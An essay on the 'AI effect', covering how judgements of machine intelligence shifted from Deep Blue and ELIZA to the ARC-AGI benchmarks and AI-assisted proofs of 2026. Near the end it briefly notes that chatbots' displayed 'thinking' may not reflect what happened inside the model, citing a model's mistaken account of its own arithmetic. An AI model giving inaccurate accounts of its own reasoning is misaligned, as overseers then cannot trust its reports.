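Turing had described something similar before the field had a name. In "Intelligence as an Emotional Concept", the last section of his 1948 report on intelligent machinery, he wrote that whether we regard a thing as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. One person may therefore consider a machine intelligent while another, who has found out the rules of its behaviour, doesn't.

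The report also contains a small experiment, which *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* identifies as the first version of the imitation game. Someone plays chess against an unseen opponent, who is either a rather poor player or a person following a chess program on paper. Turing thought the player might find it quite difficult to tell which. He added that playing against such a machine feels like pitting one's wits against something alive.

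Gonçalves calls the AI effect the "conceptual dual" of the ELIZA effect, in which people who don't know how a program works read a mind into its human-like responses. In the AI effect, experts who do know how it works underestimate its intelligence. In 1950 Turing wanted average people as interrogators, and he later specified that they should not be experts on machines. Gonçalves thinks this was because experts could explain the intelligence away.

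The ELIZA effect is not the exact opposite of the AI effect, because it concerns a particular program, while the AI effect usually concerns a whole task. The same person can show both, by believing that a chatbot is fond of her and that chess takes no thought.

In 1950, Turing predicted that by the end of the century usage would have changed enough for people to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. When a machine beat the world chess champion in 1997, many people still disputed the claim that machines think.

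### What chess was supposed to show

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, explained in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, first presented in 1949, why chess was an ideal problem to start with. Its moves and goal are exact, and it is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult. People also generally believed that playing it well required "thinking", so a successful program would force us either to admit that thinking could be mechanical or "to further restrict our concept" of it. Shannon hoped that work on chess would lead to progress on other problems. The Computer History Museum's *Opening Moves* explains that researchers thought a computer that could play chess might also solve other problems that seemed to require human intelligence.

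It was natural to expect that such a program would have to play somewhat as people do. According to Dr. Dobb's, Shannon had calculated that perfect play by checking every possible game would mean examining about $10^{120}$ games. No machine could do that, so it would need some way to choose which moves to examine. Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw wrote a program meant to imitate grandmasters, and in 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years.

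Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* quotes Hofstadter's speculation that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. Programs might one day do so, but they would be generally intelligent and as temperamental as people. Asked for a game, one of them might reply that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

IBM's Deep Blue had no views on poetry. In outline, it chose a move like this:

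1. It generated possible moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own replies to those, and so on, many moves deep.
2. It gave each position at the end of these sequences a score, using a formula that took account of things like the number of pieces and the safety of the king.
3. It assumed that each side would always choose what was best for itself, and worked backwards from the scores to find the best move available now.
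4. It discarded many sequences along the way when it could already tell they were useless.

Deep Blue could examine about 36 billion positions in the three minutes available for an average move, by the Washington Examiner's reckoning.

### The verdict on Deep Blue

Deep Blue first played Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in February 1996. It won the first game but lost the match. Kasparov (1996), in *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, recalled a move in that game that offered him a pawn for no obvious immediate return. He called it "a wonderful and extremely human move" because he might have played it himself, on instinct. He later learned that the machine had calculated far enough ahead to establish that it would win the pawn back, so the move was not a real sacrifice. He then wondered whether the move was still intelligent, given that he would have made it for quite different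 reasons.

A New York Times report that month, which The Spokesman-Review ran as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, quoted several academics on the first game. Simon said, "I would call what Deep Blue does thinking." He admitted that he had been wrong to expect selectivity rather than brute force to bring computers level with people, but pointed out that Deep Blue used both, as people do in different proportions. Searle compared Deep Blue to a pocket calculator, asked, "Does the computer worry about its next move?" and said that human intelligence requires consciousness.

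"My God, I used to think chess required thought," Hofstadter said. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but had decided that a machine can play chess without thinking deeply, as an aeroplane can fly without flapping its wings. The previous decade's progress in computer chess had persuaded him that the game was less lofty than music and literature, which he said require a soul.

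Almost 50 years earlier, Shannon had predicted that people would have to choose between admitting mechanical thinking and restricting the concept of thinking. Simon chose the first and Hofstadter the second. Searle didn't have to do either, because he had never accepted performance as a test. He is therefore not an example of the AI effect, although people often group critics like him with those who changed their standard.

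In May 1997 an improved Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5. According to Chabris, in *Brave New Chess World*, its play in the second game shocked even its developers. Judgements of its intelligence didn't improve much. A text that circulated on a scholars' mailing list that month, under the heading *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI*, called the machine less "intelligent" than the stupidest person because it reacts rather than thinks. The text also quoted Murray Campbell, one of the machine's builders, as saying there was "no psychology at work" in it. A member of the list replied that by this reasoning the Wright brothers hadn't achieved artificial flight, because their aeroplane wasn't much like a bird.

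In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) wrote that saying Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess is like saying an aeroplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings. Hofstadter had used the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. McDermott likened thinking to flying, which machines can do in their own way, while Hofstadter likened it to flapping, which machines don't need in order to fly. The comparison can't settle the disagreement, because it only works once you have decided whether "thinking" refers to a result or a way of getting it.

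McDermott did agree that Deep Blue wasn't intelligent, or was only a "little bit" intelligent, because it was so narrow. It couldn't pick up a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won. Davis, writing after the first match, noted that it couldn't even answer the question "What is checkmate?"

Hofstadter's prediction failed because he assumed that nothing could play chess that well without being able to do much else. By 2013 he had lost interest in the achievement. "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" he says in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, arguing that it explains nothing about how people play. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) notes that people largely abandoned chess as a test of intelligence once engines could win "mindlessly".

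### Explanation takes away the impression of a mind

Turing and Brooks thought that a machine seems less intelligent once we know how it works. Someone who knows the steps no longer needs to suppose that a thinker is behind them. Kasparov, for example, saw the same pawn move differently once he knew where it came from.

McDermott argued that people would react this way to any explanation of intelligence, even a correct one. To explain intelligence, a scientist has to break it down into smaller operations that aren't intelligent, so the working parts of a truly intelligent computer would look just as blind as Deep Blue's search. We credit grandmasters with insight partly because they can't observe how their own minds work. Suppose that much of a grandmaster's skill comes from comparing the position on the board with 10,000 positions she has studied. She notices only that the right one comes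 to mind. If a computer did the same thing, we would see it laboriously checking 10,000 positions and call that a trick.

A very general description of how a machine works seems to be enough to produce the AI effect. If it took a full explanation, language models should largely escape the effect, because researchers can explain only a small share of their answers. But people who have no idea how a model produced a particular proof still dismiss the proof as next-word prediction. Perhaps knowing what sort of machine it is removes the impression of a mind as effectively as knowing the details would.

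### How successful methods lose the name

McCorduck's paradox arises whatever people think about minds. Reading printed text and recognising speech were once central problems in AI. When the methods became reliable, engineers built them into scanners, telephones and dictation software, and users came to regard them as ordinary features. By 1997, McDermott wrote, most speech recognition relied on Hidden Markov Models, a mathematical technique, and a customer dictating a letter had no reason to think of it as AI.

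*Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) examines the phrase "That's not really AI, that's just...", which people complete with the name of a specific method. A speaker may mean that only a machine with general intelligence counts as AI, or she may just prefer a more exact label for something familiar and have no view on how much intelligence the task takes. The paper asks whether anyone still regards expert systems, such as MYCIN, as AI.

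Some researchers also avoided the term "AI" for a practical reason. It had a bad reputation during the "AI winters", the periods when funding and confidence collapsed.

Since the 2010s, commercial pressure has pushed the other way. The name "AI" now attracts customers and investors, so companies have a reason to apply it to software they might once have sold as statistics or automation. *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (2017) describes how the standard for success fell. Early researchers measured machine translation against human translators, because a mistranslation could cause a political crisis. Later developers needed only a product useful enough to sell, and headlines announced that AI had arrived, although according to the paper these applications fell short of the field's ambitions. The best systems today come closer to those ambitions, but the incentive to use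 the name generously remains. This incentive is not entirely new, since *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) finds grand promises of an imminent revolution throughout the field's 70-year history.

One version of Tesler's saying, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", no longer describes how people talk, because they still call chatbots AI after the chatbots succeed. Tesler's own version, which is about intelligence rather than AI, still fits some people. *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* (2024) recounts a dinner with a researcher turned entrepreneur who was impressed by the new language models but asserted that they were clearly not intelligent.

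### Protecting what is distinctively human

Tesler's explanation was that people want intelligence to be theirs alone. Van Gelder (1997) observed in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* that people lose to arcade games and pocket chess machines thousands of times a day without caring, yet people around the world followed Kasparov's match. Humanity's picture of itself seemed to be at stake. In 1996 the forecaster Paul Saffo had already asked what "the new arbitrary measure" would be after chess, and suggested the board game Go. Two decades later the program AlphaGo was beating the best Go players, and the Stanford psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin noticed that people discussing it tended to turn to what AI still couldn't do.

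Santoro and Monin tested this reaction in five studies with 5,111 participants, published in 2023. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes the main ones. The researchers listed ten attributes that people share with AI, such as using logic, using language and remembering things, and ten that seemed distinctive to humans, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and having relationships. A survey of 200 people confirmed the division. Respondents rated humans as more capable on all 20, but only slightly so on the shared attributes and much more so on the distinctive ones.

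About 800 other people then read an article, either on the AI revolution or on the remarkable qualities of trees, and rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential. In a later study, just mentioning that AI was advancing had the same effect.

The researchers had also expected people to downgrade the attributes they share with AI, but readers of the AI article thought logic and language just as essential to being human as the other participants did. This makes it hard to cite the experiments as proof of Tesler's explanation that people disown an ability once a machine has it. These participants instead put more weight on other attributes. They were also asked what it is to be human, not what it is to be intelligent. As Santoro and Monin point out, they took part before ChatGPT made language models widely known,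 and people who now use such models every day may react differently.

*Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, a later paper reporting three experiments with 920 people, did find downgrading. The first experiment divided 240 people into three groups. One read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, meaning the capacity to think and act, another read that robots were still in their infancy, and the third read nothing. They then rated seven abilities, including planning, communication and thought, from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans). The average rating was 4.65 among those who read about capable robots, 5.20 among those who read about primitive ones and 5.01 among those who read nothing. The first group's average was 0.59 standard deviations below the second's and 0.46 below the third's, which psychologists would usually call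 medium-sized effects.

The second experiment, with 350 people, produced the same result. People's ratings of the capacity for desires and emotions did not change. Participants also reported whether the line between people and machines seemed to be blurring, and that feeling statistically accounted for a small part of the effect.

The scale makes these results ambiguous, however. Someone who has just read that robots plan and communicate well may move planning towards the robots' end because it now seems essential to robots too, even if she thinks it matters just as much to people as before. Santoro and Monin avoided this ambiguity by asking only about humans. In both sets of results, though, people who had read about capable machines gave relatively more weight to whatever they thought machines lacked.

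### Judging art after the machines arrive

Creativity is a closer parallel to chess, since machines now produce pictures and music that people once took as signs of a special human gift. *Moving the Goal Posts* examined discussions in Reddit art forums and reviews on the art website Artnet, and found that after ChatGPT's release, people judging art there gave more weight to criteria that don't apply to AI. Other changes in those years could have caused this, so the researchers also ran an experiment. Participants who had first evaluated an AI-made sculpture gave such criteria more weight when judging a human-made one than participants who had seen only human work.

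In other studies, researchers changed only the label. *Defending humankind* (2023) found that people liked the same artwork less, and thought it less creative, if they believed AI had made it. The difference was larger among those who believed creativity is uniquely human. This is some of the best evidence for Tesler's explanation, because the artwork was the same and viewers with more to defend reacted more strongly to the label. But these viewers may simply be applying their belief consistently, and the result doesn't show that they adopted it to feel special.

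*Will AI art devalue human creativity?* found that the bias persisted even when AI had only assisted a human artist. But people who had first considered art made by AI alone gave that artist more credit.

Machines don't always make people think more highly of human qualities. *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (2024) found that seeing language models as human-like improved people's view of their own minds but made mental attributes seem less unique to humans. In *AI-induced dehumanization*, machines with social and emotional skills led participants to regard people, particularly employees, as less human and to treat them worse. When the machines had abilities no person could have, the effect weakened and participants tended to contrast people with machines.

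## When is it right to change the standard for intelligence?

Chen and colleagues criticise sceptics who keep changing the standard. They argue that someone who predicts machines will fail at a task, sees them succeed and simply predicts the next failure has stopped testing a hypothesis and is defending a dogma. That is a fair complaint about anyone who won't say what would change her mind. But there are also good reasons to change a standard. If half a class got full marks because somebody had leaked the exam, the school would be right to set another one.

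### Buying skill

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues in effect that people were right to stop treating skill at chess as proof that a machine is intelligent. A person who plays chess well must have learned to, using abilities that could have taught her many other things, so skill at chess is a good sign of general intelligence in people. A chess program may have no such abilities. Chollet thinks people who complain about the AI effect mistake the intelligence of the program's creators for a property of the program. He concludes that skill at a single task never demonstrates intelligence, unless the task is to learn a wide range of new skills.

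The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo takes a similar view in *AI Evaluation*. He thinks we can say that Deep Blue's research team beat Kasparov with the help of a powerful computer. But he also thinks it would be unfair to deny that some AI systems, especially those that can learn, show some intelligent behaviour.

We can't give the makers all the credit, because none of them could have beaten Kasparov without the machine. Chollet's broader point doesn't depend on who gets the credit. He says that developers can "buy" any level of skill at a fixed task with enough built-in knowledge or enough training data, and that the resulting skill tells us little about how the system would cope with anything else. He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Schematically, each task contributes

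$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

- Skill is how well the system ends up doing the task.
- Generalisation difficulty is how far the task differs from what the system has already met.
- Priors are the relevant knowledge that the system had from the start.
- Experience is the relevant information that it received while learning.

The system's intelligence is, roughly, the average of these contributions over some range of tasks. Suppose two systems with the same priors reach the same strength at an unfamiliar game, one after ten games and the other after ten million. Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't depend on how a system acquired its skill, but by Chollet's definition the first system showed far more intelligence.

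Nadin (2018) goes further in *Machine intelligence*, arguing that AI automates tasks that people associate with intelligence without being intelligent itself. In his view, people who stop calling these tasks intelligent have noticed a real difference between machines, which only react, and living things, which anticipate. He also thinks that computation has no access to meaning, so it can only mimic what is creative in life.

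The difference is harder to find than Nadin suggests. Deep Blue looked many moves ahead, so he must mean more by anticipation than predicting the future and preparing for it. If he means something that only living things can do, he can't be accused of moving the standard, but it excludes machines from the start, so no result could count against it.

### Three conditions

The leaked exam suggests when a change of standard is reasonable:

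1. The task was only ever a proxy, meaning that people cared about it as a sign of something else. Teachers want pupils to know the subject, and the marks matter only as evidence that they do.
2. The way the machine did the task shows why the proxy failed. It isn't enough to say that the machine was only computing, which doesn't explain what went wrong with this task in particular.
3. The critic states the new standard before the next result comes in, and applies it to people too. Otherwise she can always choose whatever machines haven't done yet, or demand something that most people couldn't do either.

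The same conditions should apply to lowering a standard. Some definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks when robots kept struggling with doorknobs, and those definitions meet the third condition poorly.

### Chess and conversation

Chess easily meets the first two conditions. Researchers hoped that a program that played chess well could also solve other problems, and Deep Blue's specialised search explains how it could win without being able to solve other problems.

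The record on the third condition is worse. Hofstadter moved on to music and literature, but he said these require a soul, which nobody can test for. Saffo proposed Go in advance but called whatever came next "arbitrary". Chollet's definition is clear and covers people, but he published it 22 years after Kasparov lost the rematch. People were right to stop treating chess as a sign of general intelligence, though many had nothing definite to replace it with.

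Whether it is right to change the standard set by the Turing test depends on who is changing it. Chollet regards Turing's game as mainly a device for a philosophical argument, and Hernández-Orallo says that people have mistaken it for an actual test. Both wrote this years before language models passed, so neither was rejecting the test because a machine had passed it. The results also show a flaw in the test as a proxy for intelligence, since Jones and Bergen doubled GPT-4.5's score by telling it to play a slangy introvert. A longer test with expert judges would be a reasonable replacement as long as ordinary people could pass it, but most of us would fail one that required us to defend a proof.

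Critics who said that conversation itself was beyond machines can't defend themselves this way. Landgrebe and Smith, for example, kept their conclusion after their prediction about dialogue failed.

### The ARC benchmarks

Chollet published a test along with his definition. Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only very basic knowledge, for example that objects hold together and that shapes can be symmetrical. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle. In 2020 the best of 913 competing teams solved about 20%, mainly with a program that tried huge numbers of possible rules.

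ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has the same format, but each puzzle takes people about five minutes. The winning competition entry scored 24% that year. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner scored 91.25%.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the foundation that Chollet co-founded to run the competitions, describes the third version. It consists of small games on a 64 by 64 grid, and nobody tells the player the rules or even the goal. If a typical successful person completes a level in $h$ actions and the machine takes $a$, the machine scores $(h/a)^2$, with a limit on the credit for beating people. A machine that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 therefore gets 1%. To beat the benchmark, a system has to match human efficiency, on average, in private games it has never seen.

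The human figures come from tests with 486 members of the public. Ten people tried each game, and the organisers kept only games that at least two of them finished. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this selection, so it doesn't mean that a typical person solves them all.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. By November the leading models had these scores, as given by ARC Prize's *Results* and Faisal:

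| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, developer's setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The developer's setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

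The foundation has always treated its puzzles as proxies for general intelligence, which *ARC-AGI-3* defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. That definition gives the series an end point, when nobody can design a test that ordinary people pass and machines fail. The tests therefore need not continue forever, even though *ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap between AI and human-level general intelligence as "definitionally a moving target".

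The foundation also believes the first two versions went wrong because developers trained models on enormous numbers of similar puzzles, whether or not they meant to target the benchmark. Gemini 3 Deep Think, for instance, used ARC's own numbers for the colours in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned them. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC puzzles in training, but weaker evidence that it couldn't have solved new ones without that training. The foundation credits such models with some ability to handle novelty.

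That explanation is harder to apply to the third version, because its private games deliberately differ from the public ones. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The foundation admits that it had expected efficiency to remain a difference between people and machines.

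The foundation still doesn't call Astra generally intelligent, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. This departs from its earlier position less than it may seem, since it said at the launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove general intelligence. Chollet also said that any rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards general intelligence, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The foundation did call Astra's result meaningful progress.

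The organisers changed the rules in the machines' favour after the launch. They first compared machines with the second-best of ten players, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported, and later with roughly the median player among those who finished. In August OpenAI complained that the official setup discarded its model's reasoning after every action. In September the foundation began reporting results from both that setup and one that kept the reasoning.

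Chollet could object that developers produced this skill through training too. The score counts actions in the game but not the training beforehand, which his definition would count as experience. By the same definition, though, we would have to count everything a human player learned before the game, and nobody knows how to measure that learning and a model's training data on the same scale.

The next version, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027. According to Faisal, it will focus on tasks that require genuinely new ideas. The organisers have announced this before seeing any results, as the third condition requires, but the new standard may be difficult to apply to people. The earlier versions were convincing because untrained people could pass them. If most people can't invent what the new test demands, a machine that fails it may still be as intelligent as they are.

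### The theorems of 2026

A famous open problem makes a good standard in one respect, because people know what would count as success long before anyone succeeds. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that among $n$ points in a plane, at most $n^{1+o(1)}$ pairs can be exactly one unit apart, where $o(1)$ stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. In May 2026 a model at OpenAI disproved this by constructing sets of $n$ points with $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ such pairs, where $\varepsilon$ is about $10^{-38}$. That is tiny, but it contradicts the conjecture because it doesn't shrink as $n$ grows. Will Sawin, a human mathematician, soon raised the exponent to about 1.014.

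Aaronson (2026), in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, says the computer scientist Lijie Chen apparently just gave the model the problem and got back a several-page argument. He also explains why the result might be less impressive than it sounds. Most mathematicians had tried to prove Erdős right, few geometers know the number theory used in the construction, and we hear less about the hundreds of problems the model failed to solve. He suggests AI may have been picking "medium-hanging fruits".

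The result fits the objection Marcus and his co-authors made early in the year that models mostly recombine known techniques, since the number theory already existed and the model found a new use for it. But mathematicians value such connections highly. In March, according to Understanding AI, the mathematician Terence Tao explained that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because solving one should take either a new kind of mathematics or a new link between separate areas. By that standard, recombining known techniques can be a major achievement.

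The objection is weaker against the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI's AI found in October. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each constraint links two variables, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. It states that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where nearly all the constraints can hold at once from puzzles where hardly any can. This implies that for many practical problems, the standard approximate methods are about as good as any fast method can be. Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. This is one person's early opinion, but few people are better placed to recognise a familiar technique.

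Other critics changed their reasons as the results came in. Aaronson's *On hope* lists commenters' replies to his post on the unit-distance problem. Some said that people had picked the proofs out of piles of machine-made rubbish. Others said that Erdős's problems weren't serious mathematics, or that Erdős wasn't a real mathematician. Mathematicians had admired these problems for decades, so dismissing them looks like the dogma that Chen and colleagues describe.

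Some commenters committed to a new standard, saying that AI would never contribute to deep fields such as algebraic geometry. By August, *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (Yuen, 2026) mentioned a disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in that field, among the earlier announcements. Yuen had found Erdős's problems "cool", but a new batch of results included a problem he had spent a couple of years on as a graduate student. The commenters can still say that no AI has built a whole new theory, but very few mathematicians have done that either.

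### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with Claude. He released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. A small program called the kernel does the checking, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Programmers have written versions of it in several languages, so that a bug in one is unlikely to occur in the others. The day after the announcement, Lean's developers said they had "full confidence" in the proof.

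The early reports don't make clear how much of the Riemann proof was Alpöge's own work. He trained in number theory, joined Anthropic two years ago and used an unreleased version of Claude. The New Indian Express reports him as saying that Claude left him behind in the last lap, but he was apparently talking about his earlier work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, hasn't decided whether to pay. The unit-distance result is less famous, but it is clearer evidence of what a machine can do by itself, because the model apparently worked alone.

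Tao's remark in March lets us apply the third condition. He expected a proof to need new mathematics or a new connection, and anyone who agreed with him should be ready to credit this proof with one or the other. Critics could still have a legitimate reason to revise the standard. Understanding AI notes that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to say yet whether it contains new ideas that mathematicians can use elsewhere. If it turns out to consist mostly of checking an enormous number of cases, then the problem was a poor test of originality. Until then, critics can suspend judgement about the proof's originality, but not about whether it is a proof. Mathematicians are also still checking a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI, which may show what ideas the problem needed.

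A critic may also say that mathematics is a poor proxy for general intelligence. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models can solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. This objection does well on the second condition, because a program can check proofs during training but not wedding plans. To meet the third, the critic should name some tasks now that a program can't check and say how well an ordinary person does them.

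### Three complaints about a proof

Mathematicians who dislike the Riemann proof don't all have the same complaint. Tao's, according to The New Indian Express, is that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did," and he compared the work to strip-mining. The newspaper also cites the mathematician William Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that mathematicians succeed when they help people to understand and think more clearly. But if mathematicians study the code for a few months and find ideas in it, Tao's complaint could stop being true without any change in Claude.

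The mathematician Eugenia Cheng doubts that the proof is mathematics at all. Quoted in The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, she compares it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which is a fine achievement in helicopter technology but has "nothing to do with mountaineering". If mathematics is a human activity in the way that mountaineering is, she is right, but her objection would apply equally to a machine that understood every line it wrote.

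Only the complaint that Claude doesn't understand the proof is about machine understanding. A machine could understand a proof that no person can follow, and people can learn a great deal from a textbook, which understands nothing. Checking the proof in Lean can't show whether Claude understands it, because the kernel would accept the same code however it was produced. An examiner who suspects that a student doesn't understand her own proof asks for the main idea, or changes an assumption and asks which steps still work. Mathematicians can ask Claude the same questions.

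## Why do people see a mind in a machine, and how many do?

A mathematician may find Claude's answers about its proof convincing, but people also found a computer's replies convincing 60 years ago, when the program relied on a few dozen keywords and some stock phrases. Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) named his program ELIZA, after the flower seller in *Pygmalion* who learns to speak like a duchess, and the ELIZA effect is named after the program.

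### From keyword to reply

Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explained that the program follows a script, which is a list of keywords with rules for turning a sentence that contains one of them into a reply. Weizenbaum traced what happens when someone types "You are very helpful":

1. The program looks up each word in its dictionary and finds that "you" is a keyword. It also swaps "you" for "I", which leaves "I are very helpful".
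2. It tries the first pattern listed under that keyword, "I remind you of", with any words before and after. The sentence doesn't match.
3. It tries the next pattern, "I are", again with any words on either side. This one matches, and the words left over are "very helpful".
4. The first reply listed for this pattern is "What makes you think I am" plus the leftover words, so the program prints "What makes you think I am very helpful".
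5. It records that it has used this reply, and will use a different one the next time the pattern matches.

The program would treat "You are very triangular" the same way. Some keywords outrank others. In "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" outranks "I", so the reply is "Who in particular are you thinking of". If a sentence has no keyword, the program prints something like "Please go on", or returns to an earlier remark that contained "my".

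That last trick produces the cleverest moment in the conversation Weizenbaum published. A woman mentions early on that her boyfriend made her come. Much later she types only "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come. The program had stored the earlier remark and printed it when it found no keyword, but the reply reads like the insight of a therapist who has been listening closely. Readers supply any other continuity they notice, because every other reply responds only to the line just before it, as Weizenbaum (1967) pointed out in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*.

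Weizenbaum's script imitated a psychotherapist because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If you tell a therapist that you went for a long boat ride and she says "Tell me about boats", you assume she has a reason for asking, not that she has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum called such assumptions the speaker's own contribution to the conversation.

### How good is the evidence about ELIZA's users?

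In 1966 Weizenbaum wrote that some people had been very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. He didn't say how many. The next year he wrote that he told new users to imagine they had a problem, pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist and never step out of the role. If they stepped out of it, the replies quickly got worse. So some users who seemed to believe ELIZA was human may have been following instructions. The sociologist Sherry Turkle later noticed that many users avoided questions that would confuse the program, which suggests they knew its limits and were helping it stay within them.

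The best-known story is about Weizenbaum's secretary. In the 1967 version, she had watched him work on the program for a long time, knew she was talking to a machine, and asked to try it. After typing a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room. In a recording broadcast by the podcast 99% Invisible, he says instead that he asked her to sit down at the keyboard. In 1967 he thought the story showed how well the program maintained an illusion of understanding, but in a 1976 book he wrote that short exposures to it could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

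We have only Weizenbaum's account of the secretary. Rebecca Roach searched his papers and MIT's records for her and found letters mentioning a secretary but no name, as she reports in The Conversation's *My search for the mysterious missing secretary who shaped chatbot history*. Berry and Ciston (2024) note that later writers often confuse the secretary with the woman in the published conversation. They found several versions of that conversation, some edited by hand, and suspect that Weizenbaum assembled it from more than one session. They considered whether the women were composites or even a running joke, but they accept that the secretary did use ELIZA. In August 2024 they added that they were fairly certain of her name.

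Even if the story is accurate, it is weak evidence that she saw a mind in the machine. Weizenbaum was reading what she typed, and people also want privacy when they write in a diary.

The program is better documented. Researchers recovered the original code and got it running. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) reports that it reproduced the published conversation except in two places. This confirms that ELIZA could produce those replies, but not that a distressed young woman typed the other half of the conversation. According to Team ELIZA's *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA*, the only known records of real people talking to the original program come from a separate experiment published in 1967.

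Weizenbaum could have collected better evidence. Shrager's *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for studying how people interpret a machine's words, and never meant to invent the chatbot. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) also describe it as a sophisticated platform rather than a simple imitation therapist. Weizenbaum proposed making the program gradually worse to find out when people stopped believing in it, but he never ran the experiments. The best measurement came decades later, when Jones and Bergen included ELIZA in their Turing tests.

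### Imagining an author

Bender says linguists have found that we understand a sentence by working out what the writer must have been trying to convey, using what we know about her and what she probably believes about us. This is more complicated than unpacking a meaning she packed into the sentence, which is how many people think of it. It requires us to imagine a mind behind the text. We do this automatically, so we also do it when a program produced the text.

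This explains why knowing that ELIZA is a program doesn't make the impression go away. People who have the impression aren't being stupid, because, as Shrager stresses, the illusion comes from the ordinary process by which we make sense of everything. Weizenbaum compared it to a cocktail party, where we often reply appropriately to things we haven't quite understood.

People can see a mind in something that uses no words. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) recalls a classic experiment in which people watched triangles and circles moving around and described a scene of pursuit, conflict and escape. One explanation is that our ancestors were safer seeing too many minds than too few, since mistaking a bush for a predator is much less dangerous than missing a real one. Freire and colleagues call seeing a mind in words "linguistic pareidolia",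 by analogy with seeing faces in clouds.

Seeing a mind in ELIZA is not quite like seeing shapes in clouds, because Weizenbaum wrote the rules behind ELIZA's replies. The question "Who in particular are you thinking of" relies on his knowledge that people who complain about "everybody" usually have someone specific in mind. A user who senses a mind behind that question is right, but the mind was Weizenbaum's. A language model's reply is much harder to trace to a particular person, because nobody wrote the rule that produced it.

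### Names, voices and "thinking"

Designers can strengthen the impression that a machine has a mind. Freire and colleagues distinguish anthropomorphism, which is how people interpret a system, from anthropomorphic design, which is how developers build and present it. Developers commonly give a system a human name, face or voice, and have it take turns in conversation, use emotional language or call itself "I". Some voice systems also hesitate and say "um", which makes them sound more natural. Bender blames the chat format in particular, which today's chatbots share with ELIZA.

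Most of these features are no evidence of what a system can do. A recorded announcement can include a warm "I'm sorry", and a cash machine can display "Thank you" without being grateful.

The "thinking" that many chatbots display before they answer is a harder case. The word suggests a person pausing to reflect, and the text on screen may be only a summary. But models trained to reason at length often do give better answers when they write out their working, so the display can reflect something real about how the system works. It still isn't a reliable account of everything that happened inside the model, as Claude's mistaken explanation of its own addition showed.

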